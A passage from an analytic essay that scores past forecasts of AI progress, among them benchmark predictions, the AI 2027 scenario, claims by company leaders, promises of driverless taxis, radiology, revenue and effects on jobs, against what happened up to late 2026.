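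The contest also excluded MATH results from models that used calculators or ran code. In August 2023, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code, about 15 points above the official record from two months earlier. One commenter on Steinhardt's review defended the rule because a simple program can solve many math competition problems by trying every possible answer. Another thought tools should count as part of an AI system. A forecaster who correctly expected companies to give their models tools could still get the official score wrong.

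Scores also depend on who runs the test. The 24% for o3 on FrontierMath came from OpenAI, while Epoch AI's tests gave at most 18.7%. The final score for 2025 also came from Epoch AI's tests, so progress during the year was somewhat greater than the official figures imply.

A forecast can look too fast if nobody has reported what the best models can do. The RE-Bench result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and stronger, untested models might have scored higher. Early scores can also understate what models can do. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error from six points to nearly 13. An update in July 2025 also changed most of OSWorld's tasks, and about a tenth rely on live websites, so scores from different months are not strictly comparable.

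A benchmark is saturated when AI scores come so close to its maximum that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists MMLU among the saturated tests that have led researchers to look for harder ones. Companies eventually stop reporting results on old tests. The highest official score then stops rising, and long-range forecasts of it turn out too high, as probably happened with some older tests in the Metaculus tournament.

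### Extending the curve

Fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores requires estimating its steepness and ceiling, and a few early scores provide little information about either. SWE-bench scores reached about 81% by the end of 2025. They would have passed 99% by then if they had continued to rise by 4.0 a year in log-odds after 2024.

Epoch AI's review of the AI Digest survey describes a similar mistake its writer made about FrontierMath. In May 2025 he expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and even 75% seemed reasonable to him. Simulations of benchmark progress supported this forecast, as did the mix of problems, about a quarter of which were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level. The actual score was 40.7%. He later thought that he had relied too much on the jump from o3 and that the difficulty levels did not match what was hard for AI.

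His figure was 34 points too high for its date, but it was less than nine months too early, since the score had passed 75% by September 2026. When scores are rising quickly, a small error in timing produces a large error in percentage points.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced that AI Digest was repeating its survey for 2026. Most of the questions concern the end of the year. Some individual forecasts have already proved too low. One, discussed in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), was a January prediction that the METR task time horizon, at a 50% success rate, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March it already seemed clearly too conservative. The time horizon has no percentage ceiling, so the shape of the scale can't explain the miss. The same forecaster expected about 80% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a rise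 of 1.8 in log-odds from the previous year's result. By September the actual rise was 3.1, although the score was by then close to the ceiling.

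## Scenarios and predictions by company leaders

Panels and surveys mostly underestimated AI progress over one or two years. If overly fast short-run forecasts are common anywhere, they should be common among forecasts of very fast progress, such as the scenario *AI 2027* and predictions by the heads of AI companies. Both were too fast about 2025, but the size of the error depends on how one interprets them.

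### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might develop from 2025 to the end of 2027. In this scenario, AI takes over programming at the leading AI company in March 2027. By the end of that year it is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at nearly everything. The early chapters contain figures that readers could check.

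In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's five authors, graded its predictions about 2025. For each quantity, they estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier, which is 1 if progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 if it was half as fast. Overall, they put it at about 0.65. OpenAI's market value, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion by June, but OpenAI reached that value in October. The increase took six months instead of two, so the pace was about a third of the scenario's.

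The scenario's intelligence explosion runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, dividing those times by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought mid-2028 to mid-2030 more likely, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

Computing power grew mostly at the pace the scenario predicted and OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, but scores on SWE-bench Verified rose far more slowly. AI also sped up AI research less than the scenario predicted, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the early 2025 speed-up. They had started from too high a figure, as respondents to the AI Digest survey did on SWE-bench Verified.

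At an 80% success rate, METR's task time horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors published, so that curve was much too fast. But it contained an error, and the curve their model should have produced was about right, with actual growth at 1.04 times its pace. Naam objects that the scenario's time horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work inside the company, and 114 times as long as Google's. But the authors were forecasting METR's measure, so the comparison is a better argument against inferring research ability from test tasks than against the forecast.

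The overall grade also depends on how one averages the predictions. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so they raise the average. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged within each subject before combining the subjects, which gave 58–66%. They preferred this lower figure because their main uncertainty was what AI could do with a given amount of computing power, not how much there would be.

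In July 2026, they added that newer data suggested a pace of about 75%, and Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90%. The later grading left out some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which may explain part of the improvement. The lag in months hardly changed. A pace of 65% over the nine months to the end of 2025 means a lag of about three months, and 75% over the 15 months to July 2026 means a lag of just under four. This looks more like an early delay than a predicted growth rate that was too high throughout, but the figures are too rough to be sure.

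### A most likely path is not a median

In November 2025, the authors added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their median dates were somewhat later. So even if their probabilities are right, events will tend to come later than in the scenario.

The difference between the scenario's timeline and the authors' own forecast was large enough to matter for the grading. In the scenario, the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task as well as the best engineers but much faster and more cheaply, arrives 23 months after publication. *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata's collection of forecasts on the website LessWrong, lists the authors' rough median as 2028. That is 33 to 45 months after publication, which implies 51–70% of the scenario's pace. On this reading, the 65% result was about what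 the authors should have expected, and the later results were faster. But this assumes that they expected delays to be spread evenly. If they thought 2025 would go as described and only the last steps would take longer, their forecasts for 2025 were too fast.

### The authors change their minds twice

During 2025, the authors moved their dates later. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. They then moved their dates earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mentions the rapid growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reached annualised revenue of $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

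By August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. This is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that it would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. This was a large change for Lifland, whose model in 2025 had put the milestone in March 2032 with every input set to his median estimate.

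Lifland and colleagues' main reason was a report from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

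If METR is right, people known for expecting very fast progress made a forecast three months ahead that was much too low. However, METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues warned that they had written their update quickly and might have made modelling errors. The speed-up is also just one of the scenario's many predictions, so it can be ahead of schedule while most of the others are behind.

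The 2026 revisions all moved the dates earlier, which is consistent with the authors reacting too slowly to news. But the 2025 revisions had moved the dates later, so anyone who extrapolated from them would have wrongly expected further delays. The new dates also don't show that the original ones were right, because the superhuman AI researcher does not exist yet.

### A five-year forecast from 2021

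*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is a scenario covering 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo wrote a plausible history of 2022, then assumed it was true and wrote one for 2023, and so on. With this method, an early mistake can carry over into every later year.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims about the scenario's first three years. Seven of the nine claims about 2022 were fully correct, as were five of the ten about 2023 and seven of the 16 about 2024. Nine others were partly correct or ambiguous, and seven were wrong, five of them about 2024. Accuracy was lower for later years, but the grades don't show whether the wrong claims predicted progress that was too fast or too slow.

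The dated claims in the table come from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* and from Collier's (2026) *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview in which Collier went through the essay with Kokotajlo.

| Claim in the 2021 essay | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats people at the negotiation game Diplomacy | 2025 | Late 2022 | Too slow |
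| US restricts chip exports to China | Mid-2024 | Late 2022 | Too slow |
| Regular users of chatbots in 2026 | Hundreds of millions | Billions, by Kokotajlo's account | Too slow |
| AI assistants become useful | 2026 | 2026 | On time |
| Chip shortage eases | 2024 | It grew worse | Too fast |
| AI propaganda surges | 2024–26 | Much less than forecast | Too fast |
| Internet splits into separate ideological systems | By 2026 | It did not | Too fast |

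Kokotajlo qualifies the Diplomacy result because Meta's AI, Cicero, matched human players only when they did not know it was a machine. He was also right that developers would shift from making models bigger to letting them work longer before answering.

Nardo (2026) concludes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical forecasts held up while most of the political and cultural ones failed. *AI 2027* has a similar weakness. In its scenario, China centralises its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, but companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete independently. Collier suggested to Kokotajlo that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long physical projects take, such as building chip factories. Kokotajlo agreed about the factories but rejected the general rule, pointing out that he had correctly forecast no effect on economic growth by 2026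 and had underestimated the use of chatbots.

Together, Kokotajlo's two scenarios look a little like Amara's law. His forecasts for the rest of 2025 were too fast, while his five-year forecasts of AI were about right or slightly too slow. But he made the two sets of forecasts almost four years apart, and most of the 2021 essay's claims about 2022 were correct, not too fast. The essay is also famous because so much of it came true, so it is a poor guide to how accurate such scenarios usually are.

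Another scenario-like forecast, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as undecided. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, was about competition rather than the speed of progress.

### What company leaders said

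The best-known prediction by a company leader comes from Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. He made it at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York on 10 March 2025, according to Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months*. Amodei said that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and that in a year "we may be in a world" where it writes nearly all of it.

He did not specify whose code. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers it charitable to read the claim as covering Anthropic alone, and tests that reading in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025). In October 2025, seven months after the prediction, it estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's staff added to shared projects, and 90% only on a minority of teams. Counting scripts that people run once and throw away would bring the company's figure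 closer to 90%. The same month, Amodei called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly.

Redwood Research expected the 90% figure to take 9 to 15 months in all. By that estimate, if Amodei's median was 4.5 months, he was 4.5 to 10.5 months too early, and the change took two to three times as long as he thought. His error would be larger for the whole software industry. The second half of his prediction is harder to score because he said only that it "may" happen. Redwood Research also doubted that AI writing 90% of the code would even double engineers' productivity, since much of the extra code would have little value. Even a correct forecast of AI's share of the code could therefore lead people to overestimate its effects.

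OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote on his blog in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change companies' output. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. That seems fair for general assistants, which struggled to attract users in 2025, as Lifland and Kokotajlo note. But programmers took up coding agents quickly, and Claude Code's usage grew more than tenfold in its first three months. The prediction was right if it meant only that the first agents might start work in 2025, but probably too early if it meant that they would noticeably change companies' output.

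Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, wrote in 2024 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." jessicata rates this mostly false, while noting that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025, Musk said that superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". If he meant smarter at everything, this prediction will almost certainly fail too. In November 2026, even Lifland and colleagues gave only a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

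Anthropic also has an official forecast, and Redwood Research believes it is the only AI company with one. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners' abilities in most disciplines. One reader of jessicata's list argued that this covers only tasks a prizewinner could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks, not discoveries that take years. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, which meets even the stricter standard in that field. Anthropic's forecast covers most other disciplines too, and its deadline has not passed.

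jessicata graded 11 predictions about 2025, including those by Amodei and Musk. Eight failed because AI did not get as far as predicted, and one because it got further. Another was partly right, and the only fully correct one came from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies. jessicata warns that people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect fast progress. This is the usual problem with one-sided ledgers.

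Some of the failures were near misses. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 2025. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in 2025 that AI "world-class mathematicians" would probably emerge within a year. Todd counts him among the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and reports that Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

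### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In October 2026, Todd compared how several groups of forecasters had done over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders were almost the only group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests it would have been reasonable to assume that whatever leaders predicted in six months would take six to 18 months.

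This rule allows a prediction to come true on time or to take up to three times as long, which means a pace of 33–100%. Amodei's claim about code roughly fits, as does *AI 2027*. But the rule is so loose that many missed predictions don't yet contradict it. Musk made his first claim in 2024 about the end of 2025, so tripling the time moves the deadline to the end of 2027 or later. Altman's claim about agents would have until the end of 2027.

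The groups also answered different questions. Todd's evidence on experts and superforecasters is mostly numerical forecasts of test scores, time horizons and revenue, while the leaders' best-known claims are about AI doing people's work or surpassing them altogether. Expert forecasts of benchmark scores were often too low, so leaders might have looked less optimistic if they had forecast the same scores. Some of the leaders' claims are so vague that a sympathetic reader and a hostile one could disagree by a year about when they came true.

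Progress was unusually fast during the 18 months Todd reviews, which makes any cautious group look bad. The claim that "almost everyone" underestimated AI is also too broad. On FrontierMath in 2025, the AI Digest survey was about right and the small Metaculus crowd was much too high. In Todd's own panel forecasts, three results fell inside his ranges and two were far above them. He also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

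Still, the contrast between leaders and outsiders matches the experiments on the planning fallacy. Like the students and their observers, leaders and panels erred in opposite directions at similar horizons, so the length of the horizon alone cannot explain their errors. It is less clear whether the leaders were optimistic because they believed in their own plans. Redwood Research points out that Amodei had an incentive to make AI progress look faster than it was, and either that incentive or sincere belief in his plans could have led him to name a date that was too early.

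## Forecasts of adoption, revenue and jobs

Company leaders also made the boldest forecasts about driverless cars, and most of the dates they named have passed. The use of AI depends on permits, factories, customers and staff, so forecasts of it are likely to be too fast in the short run, even though benchmark forecasts mostly were not. Forecasts about driverless cars and radiology were too fast, but forecasts of AI companies' revenue were much too low.

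### What counts as deployment

A company may say it has deployed a technology when it starts a trial, when customers can pay for it, or when most of the people who could use it do. Years or decades can separate these stages. Suppose someone predicted in 2017 that Americans would be using driverless taxis by 2021:

| Meaning of "using driverless taxis" | When it happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The public can ride somewhere with nobody in the driver's seat | 2020, near Phoenix | Correct |
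| Anyone can hail one across a major city | 2024, San Francisco | Three years too early |
| The cars need no remote human help | Not yet | At least five years too early |
| Most US ride-hailing trips are driverless | Not yet (0.27% in late 2024) | At least five years too early |

The meaning of "self-driving" has changed too. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, recalls that it once meant a family car that would take people wherever they asked. It now mostly means a taxi service. Engineers call a car "level 4" if it never needs a person to take over within a set area and in suitable weather. Brooks thinks Waymo's cars fall short of this because they can call on remote staff for guidance, though passengers may disagree because they see nobody in the driver's seat.

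### Promises about driverless cars

In August 2016, Ford said it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals on the road within five years (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). The car was meant for a ride-hailing service, and Ford planned to make it in high volumes (Automotive Testing Technology International, 2016), but never put it into service. Uber planned to buy up to 24,000 Volvos for a self-driving fleet, according to The Robot Report, but sold its self-driving business in 2020.

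General Motors (GM) told investors in November 2017 that it would launch fleets of driverless taxis in several dense cities in 2019, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017). Cruise, the company GM had bought for this purpose, began charging for driverless rides in 2022, only in San Francisco. GM suspended the service in late 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. It closed the service for good in December 2024.

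Waymo built a working service but is also far behind its original plan. In *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (March 2018), Waymo announced that it would add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars to its fleet "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips a day. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) said it would build them in the first two years of production, and Dezeen's *Jaguar reveals driverless I-Pace cars for Google's Waymo project* gave the date as 2022.

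*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles of all kinds in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. If it succeeds, it will have taken almost ten years to do what it expected to do in four or five. Even that plan may be optimistic. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, which would require doubling its fleet in ten weeks.

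Waymo is further behind its projection for trips than for cars. It was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). That is about 57,000 a day, or 6% of the million daily trips it had projected. The 2018 plan assumed that each car would make 50 trips a day, so 4,000 cars would have made 200,000 a day.

Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that senior executives made around 2017. Eighteen of them had dates up to 2025, and by his count none had come true by January 2026. He collected the predictions to show how strong the hype was. He also doesn't accept cars that rely on remote help, so a more lenient judge might count some of the predictions as correct, but those about Ford's car and GM's 2019 fleets failed by any definition.

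Some forecasts failed within months. In October 2025, Tesla's CEO, Elon Musk, said the company would have 500 driverless taxis in Austin by the end of the year. The service had started with about 30, each with an employee in the front passenger seat, and by November he was promising only to double the fleet. He also wanted to expand to six other cities by the end of 2025, but Brooks found the service in none of them.

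Waymo's recent promises have been more accurate. It said it would add Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did so. It then promised five more US cities for 2026, for a total of ten, and by late October it was operating in 15. But in February it also said new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during the year, including some abroad, and it was well short of that with two months left.

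The companies' promises were too fast at horizons of a few months, two years and five years. That supports the short-run half of Amara's law, but it also means the promises were still too fast well into the medium term. GM made a promise about two years ahead and was about three years late in offering even a small service. Waymo made a promise four or five years ahead and will be about five years late. The companies seem more likely to have overestimated the pace throughout than only in the near future.

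Outsiders have also made forecasts about driverless taxis. In 2025, the median member of the expert panel predicted that driverless cars would make 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the public's median was 12%. To rise from 0.27% to 20% in six years, the share would have to roughly double every year. Waymo more than tripled its rides in 2025, to 15 million. But its California rides in September 2026 were only 50% higher than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

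### Why the cars came late

The companies missed their first deadlines mainly because the cars were not good enough. GM's president, Dan Ammann, told investors in 2017 that when the company could remove the driver would depend on safety, according to Vanian (2017). In 2019, Cruise postponed its launch to do more testing.

Even Waymo's cars still need human help. In California, its remote staff helped stopped cars about 162,000 times in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly four times per 100 rides. Hubbard's figures work out at once every 200 miles, though they may leave out help given to moving cars. Brooks had written that cars were thought to need help every few miles. The need for help can surge. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent staff so many requests to confirm what to do that a backlog built up. Some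 cars blocked junctions while they waited, and Waymo suspended the service.

Regulation has slowed expansion, but it probably hasn't been the main obstacle. In August 2026, California's regulator allowed Waymo to expand across 18 counties, but Waymo said it would do so gradually. Waymo had also chosen to take its cars off freeways for more than two months that year. Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* attributes the pause to several safety incidents.

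The risk of being responsible for a crash can stop a company. Uber's plan for 24,000 Volvos was in doubt in 2018 after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and Cruise never recovered from its accident. In both cases the technology failed, and the failure had legal and political consequences. When a human driver kills a pedestrian, other people are still allowed to drive.

Once driverless cars work, cost matters most. GM's Cruise cars had driven more than five million miles without a driver, but GM still gave up on driverless taxis, citing the "considerable time and expense" of expanding the business, according to S&P Global. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that loss came from the division's other businesses, but Waymo also has clear inefficiencies. Its cars in California drove 47.9% of their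 miles that quarter without a passenger.

### A sceptic's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight. He has graded them every January since and plans to continue until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. The table gives some of them, with their status in 2026:

| Prediction | No earlier than | What had happened |
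|---|---|---|
| The field agrees on the next big thing in AI after deep learning | 2023 | Large language models, 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city take people wherever they want | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco, 2024, with remote help |
| Driverless taxis serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 15 US cities in October 2026 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
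| A robot carries a package from a van to inside the front door | 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot helps elderly people wash, get out of bed and use the toilet | 2028 | No solid demonstration of any one task |

Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well but were a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic. His record supports the view that most people expected robots and self-driving cars too soon.

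However, the form of Brooks's predictions makes his record look better than it otherwise would. A prediction of "no earlier than 2027" is correct if the event happens in 2027, in 2060 or never, and is wrong only if progress is faster than expected. His prediction about electric cars counts as correct, although he now says it was probably "wildly optimistic". Some of his other predictions give a latest date, so they can fail if progress is slower than expected. For example, he predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now considers that prediction in grave danger of failing.

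Brooks also grades himself. The taxi service in San Francisco arrived eight years before his earliest date, which looks like a clear underestimate. He puts it in a separate category for things that appear to have happened but differ from what people had promised. The distinction is reasonable, since remote staff raise costs, but it lets him avoid counting his clearest miss. In mid-2026, he settled seven predictions before their dates had arrived. He settled the one about 50 cities because he could not see Waymo going from ten cities to 50 in 2027. By October, Waymo was already in 15 cities and listed 15 more as next, so he had underestimated its growth over those few months. Reaching 50 by the end of 2027 remains unlikely.

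On the most lenient definition, the companies' promises for two to five years ahead were too fast and Brooks's forecast for 14 years ahead was too slow. Together they look like evidence for Amara's law. But the short-term forecasts came from companies selling a product and the long-term one from their best-known critic, so the difference may come from who was forecasting.

### Radiologists

Hinton's 2016 prediction was less definite than people tend to remember. He said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten, which extends his deadline from 2021 to 2026.

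His advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. The 17.3% rise in the number of US radiologists covers 2014 to 2023, so some of it came before he spoke, but the profession clearly did not shrink. A country that had followed his advice would have had no new radiologists from the early 2020s, when demand was still growing.

Hinton's claim about capability was more accurate for narrow tasks. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 80,000 women, radiologists who worked with AI had 44% fewer scans to read and found at least as many cancers. However, most AI products for radiology look for one or a few conditions on one kind of scan. Radiologists read many kinds, compare them with a patient's history, advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but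 not the direction.

Radiologists were also slow to adopt the tools. In a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology, about 30% of respondents used AI in their work. In a 2024 European survey, about 48% did. Forecasters who expected AI to become a common aid by the mid-2020s were therefore roughly right, but those who expected it to replace radiologists were far too early.

Regulation and liability matter more in radiology than they did for the first driverless cars, which were initially delayed because they could not do the job. AI became good at some radiology tasks well before anyone would let it do them alone. Regulators have mostly approved the products as aids, so a doctor still has to read the scan and sign the report. A hospital that let software work alone would be held responsible for the tumours it missed. As long as a doctor is required, the hospital pays for the software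 on top of the doctor's salary, so even excellent software may save little.

### Revenue and public concern

Forecasts of AI revenue were wrong in the opposite direction. The table combines results from the AI Digest survey, as Epoch AI reports them, with later results from Todd. Annualised revenue is a company's current revenue projected over a full year.

| Forecast | Date | Forecast value | Result |
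|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (AI Digest survey) | End of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | End of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company (*AI 2027*) | September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem (AI Digest survey) | End of 2025 | 2% | 0.625% |

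The AI Digest respondents expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else, but their revenue forecasts a year ahead were still only about half the actual figure. Some may have thought the question was about total revenue for 2025 rather than annualised revenue. Epoch AI doubts that this was common, because nine of the 33 written explanations explicitly mentioned annualised revenue and only two were clearly about the full year.

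An outdated starting figure explains more of the error. The survey gave combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but the total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have produced about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The old figure accounts for about 40% of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year and many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

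The same people overestimated public concern. About 0.4% of Americans had named technology as the country's most important problem in 2024. The median respondent expected that share to rise roughly fivefold, but it rose by about half. Some of those with the highest forecasts thought that job losses and worries about AI safety would draw attention. Others may have picked a small round number. The group made errors in opposite directions over the same forecast period, as the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did on AI and climate technology.

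Todd predicted that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but thinks this may be too high.

Revenue probably grew faster than fleets of driverless taxis partly because AI companies sell software to people who already have computers. They need data centres, but they don't have to put a new vehicle on the road for every few customers or get permission city by city. The planning fallacy may also explain part of the contrast, because the promises about cars came mostly from companies describing their own products, while the revenue forecasts in the table came from outsiders. Brooks's record suggests that the technology matters too, because he was an outsider and a sceptic and still expected too much of robots and electric cars.

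### AI at work

In November 2024, generative AI assisted with about 4.1% of US working hours. Todd reports that most of the expert panel expected 4% at the end of 2025, which would have meant no growth. The actual figure was 5.7%. The median expert's forecast for 2030 was 18%, compared with 10% for the public. Reaching 18% requires growth of about 27% a year, and the share grew by 39% in roughly the first year. At that rate, it would pass 18% in 2029.

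Whether an adoption forecast proves correct also depends on the measure used. Someone who asks an AI system one question a week counts as a user in a survey of workers but adds almost nothing to the share of work hours that involve AI. A forecast that most office workers would soon use AI could therefore be correct even if AI played a part in only a small fraction of their work.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the pace of AI's effects depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Firms have to learn what the technology is good for, check its output and rearrange jobs around it, and none of this speeds up just because a new model scores higher on a test. Radiology fits their view well, and so do the years Waymo took to get from its first driverless rides to a sizeable fleet.

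Revenue is the best evidence against the claim that organisations can barely use AI. Epoch AI points out that revenue grew faster than either optimists or sceptics expected. It contrasts this with a common view that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics do. Customers can cancel a subscription that is not worth the money, so growth this large is hard to explain if they get little use from the product.

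But revenue can grow quickly without changing much of the economy. Annualised revenue of $100 billion, which includes sales abroad, is about a third of one percent of US GDP. Programmers were among the first to pay for AI agents, and their work is unusually easy to hand over because software can test the result. Rapid growth in programming does not show that hospitals or courts will change as quickly. The revenue figures contradict a strong version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, in which organisations delay every use of AI, but are consistent with a weaker version, in which the delays are long where mistakes are serious and hard to detect.

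### Jobs, productivity and growth

According to Todd, the forecasters who expected no large effect on jobs or GDP by 2026 were right. Smaller effects are harder to rule out. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence up to early 2026 and finds it mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other groups. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of US occupations had remained broadly stable.

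*Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports on an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing alone does not prove that Waymo was the cause. If driverless taxis do take work from drivers, the effect will appear first in cities like Los Angeles and will barely show up in national employment figures.

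Economists' estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ widely, and the statistics cannot yet show which is right. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the near term. The OECD estimated that it would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to AI. Although the measures differ, these estimates imply gains over two years of roughly 0.1% and 0.8–2.6%. Productivity growth often varies by a percentage point from one year to the next for other reasons, so the smaller gain would be undetectable and the larger one could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation. If the productivity J-curve applies to AI, official figures will also understate the early gains.

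In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The earliest date has passed without unemployment on that scale, but the period runs until May 2030, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. The expert panel expected much less disruption. It forecast that white-collar employment would grow by 2% by 2030, compared with the 6.8% that past trends imply.

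Karger and colleagues also asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The median respondent in every group expected annual GDP growth of 2.5%, above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect over the medium term. The economists saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030, but most expected the economy to stay close to past trends. They cited slow adoption, an ageing population and possible shortages of infrastructure.

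The survey then asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the median economist predicted growth of only 3.5% a year. By 2050, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55%, and the experts attributed about half of that fall, or around ten million jobs, to AI. The economists disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would exist. An economist could therefore predict every benchmark score correctly and still forecast growth far too high or too low.

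## Forecasts made ten years or more ahead

The economists' forecasts for 2050 cannot be scored for decades, but many older long-range forecasts of AI can already be scored, and they include large errors in both directions. In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In December 2024, AI researchers expected AI to need about 30 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but it took less than two.

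### Predictions from 1957 to 1972

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their original texts. Simon made his chess prediction in a talk. He also said that within ten years a computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". In 1960 he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Many people date this sentence to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books.

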